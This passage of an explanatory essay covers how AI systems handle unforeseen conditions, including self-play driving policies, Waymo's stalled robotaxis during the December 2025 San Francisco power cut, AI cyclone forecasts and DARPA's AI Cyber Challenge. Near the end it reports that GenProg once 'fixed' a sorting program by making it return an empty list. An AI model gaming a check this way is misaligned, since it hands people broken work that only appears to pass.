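KataGo's losses are a reason for caution about such a figure. Copies of the same policy can share a mistaken expectation without ever exposing it, for example that an oncoming car will always give way in a narrow street. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Pictura* (2026) points out that the simulated drivers also act on data taken straight from the simulator, which hardly any sensor on a real car could supply.

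*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to repeat Gigaflow's results using different software, with the longer-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The new policies performed worse than Gigaflow. This suggests that self-play alone doesn't guarantee good driving, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the researchers had made major changes to the training.

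On a real road, people cannot wait for a crash to correct a car's driving policy, so they have to decide beforehand what the car should do when the policy is uncertain.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its history, and they had worked during smaller outages.

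On the day of the fire, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they also sent staff so many requests that the staff fell behind. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The vehicles had no notable difficulty with the dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

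Requests for remote help can back up quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 a minute. They can easily keep up if the cars send 10 a minute, but if the cars send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A new request then waits seven and a half minutes, while the car that sent it stands at the junction. Waymo's real numbers are unknown because the company declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

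Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle apparently could not proceed without help. It says that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the vehicle. SFCTA wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

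The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Members of the public phoned in most of the reports, and the agency thinks staff recorded too few because they were busy with the emergency. A stationary Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

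Stopping and asking for help is often a graceful way to fail, and a single car that did so would have caused little trouble. The theoretical work on asking for help assumes one agent with a mentor who always answers. Lehman and colleagues had warned that copies of one policy can all fail together. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars following the same rule overloaded the people they relied on by needing help at the same time. Firefighters then had to do some of the work themselves, moving cars out of their way.

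Lehman and colleagues include power outages in a list of future events that nobody can fully anticipate. City officials, however, say in their filing that everyone knows large outages and earthquakes will happen, whatever companies call them. This kind of event does seem predictable, even if its date is not. Waymo had also encountered dark traffic signals before, so the gap in its plans was the effect of so many at once.

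The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out, and a way to inform its cars that a whole region has lost power. The alert is sensible because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting an outage first. But it covers only one kind of request, so it might not detect a flood that leaves the traffic lights working. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

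In its blog post and its answer to the regulator about the outage, Waymo did not explain how it trained its driving software. The episode is therefore evidence about how a whole service responds to unexpected events, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

### Driving in another country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues gave driving abroad as an example of what machine learning could not yet do. They thought it exceedingly ambitious to expect a driving policy trained only in the United States to work in the United Kingdom without further training. People regularly make this switch, though with some discomfort.

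The difficulty resembles the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. American roads vary in many ways, but traffic keeps to the right on nearly all of them. A policy could learn to look left for the nearest oncoming car, just as the game program learned to run right, and training on more American driving would not correct it.

An engineer could solve much of this problem by mirroring the camera images, so that a British road looked like an American one, and then reversing the steering. This would make signs unreadable, and it wouldn't teach the policy any British rules. More importantly, the engineer would be supplying the knowledge the policy lacked. The harder test is whether a policy could detect the difference and adjust by itself.

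Gigaflow's results do not settle the claim, because the reported distance was driven on simulated roads among simulated drivers. A London service would not settle it either if the company collected British data or adjusted its software before opening, because the claim is about an unchanged policy. To test it fairly, researchers would have to freeze the policy before the move and count how often a safety driver had to take over.

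Self-driving cars can also meet difficult conditions in areas where they already operate. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Construction zones are familiar to human drivers, but they change the lanes a car would normally follow. As in the power cut, people were the last safeguard, this time by taking the cars off those roads.

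### Storms outside the record

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. A model predicts how the atmosphere will change, and training adjusts its network to reduce the error. This is supervised learning, in which each example comes with its correct answer, so the model has no reward to exploit. It can still do badly when a storm is unlike those in its training data.

Researchers can test whether a weather model can predict unfamiliar storms by removing strong storms from its training data, so that any strong storm in the test is new to the model. Meteorologists use "grey swan" for an extreme event that they can imagine but that the record doesn't contain. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whether AI models can predict grey swan tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites their paper among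 evaluations that found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. These evaluations raised the concern that AI forecasts succeed mainly in conditions that are well represented in training.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar result for storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted cyclone paths better overall than conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. But it did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. So few storms do this that they barely affect the average, so a good average can hide the weakness.

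More recent models have done better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tests three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. These models produce many forecasts at once to show how uncertain they are, and one of the measures in the study takes this into account:

score = average distance from the outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

A lower score is better. The second average covers every pairing of forecasts, including each one with itself. If a model forecasts wind speeds of 40 and 60 metres per second and the storm reaches 50, both averages are 10, so the score is 10 minus half of 10, or 5. If both forecasts had been 60, the score would be 10, because they would be just as far off on average but have no spread.

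By this measure, both of the operational AI models in the study outperformed the leading European physics-based forecast, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. These results count against assuming that AI models are generally poor at forecasting cyclones. The earlier concern remains, because good results on a large set of cyclones may not extend to one stronger than any in the training data.

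An event may also be new to one region but familiar in another. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a later paper on Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall, in which Sun and colleagues discuss predicting such events by "translocation". In principle, a model that has learned from similar storms elsewhere could apply that knowledge in Dubai. This would not help with a storm that has no close counterpart anywhere.

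When an unusual storm forms, forecasters can't check a learned model's five-day forecast against the outcome until the storm has moved. They do have an unusually good fallback in physics-based models, which don't need data from similar storms because the laws of motion and heat hold in a record storm as they do in an ordinary one. If the learned and physics-based forecasts disagree sharply, forecasters have a reason for caution days before the outcome is known.

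### Software flaws that nobody had reported

Programmers regularly overlook flaws in their own work, but they can often confirm one quickly once someone points it out. In many cases they can confirm it with a test that makes the program crash or do something it should never do, even if nobody knew about the flaw in advance.

DARPA, which also ran SAIL-ON, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build fully automated systems that secure open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the scoring rewarded teams for finding flaws, proving they existed and repairing them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. The rules prohibited people from intervening while the systems ran. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams combined language models with older methods of examining a program's code or observing it as it runs.

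Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in the software, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the combined results. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted:

| Type of flaw | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 54 of 70 | 43 |
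| Real, in programs written in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in programs written in Java | 12 | 11 |

The division by programming language comes from CyberScoop. The planted flaws are better for measuring performance, because the organisers knew how many there were and could count the 16 that every team missed, while nobody knows how many real flaws remained. But the real flaws are better evidence about surprises, since even the organisers didn't know about them. A planned test can therefore find something its designers never imagined, provided it has a general way to recognise success. The 18 real flaws may still have been of familiar kinds.

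A mistaken guess about a flaw also wasted only a little money and did no harm to anyone who used the software. The systems made 1.9 million requests to language models, and the final cost $359,000 in computing and model fees, or about $152 for each successful task. These results are more than a year old, and newer language models would probably do better.

A crash is a useful signal of a software flaw, but some flaws don't cause one. Suppose a hospital's booking program shows patients one another's appointments. It may run without crashing and pass every test, because whoever wrote the tests didn't think to check who could see each appointment. Finding this flaw requires knowing that appointments are private.

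Repairs raise a similar difficulty, because a repair that stops a crash may also stop the program from doing its job. GenProg once "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Developers still have to decide whether to accept a repair. For three of the eleven Java repairs, the systems had not supplied a proof of the flaw, so the developers had to judge whether there was anything to fix.
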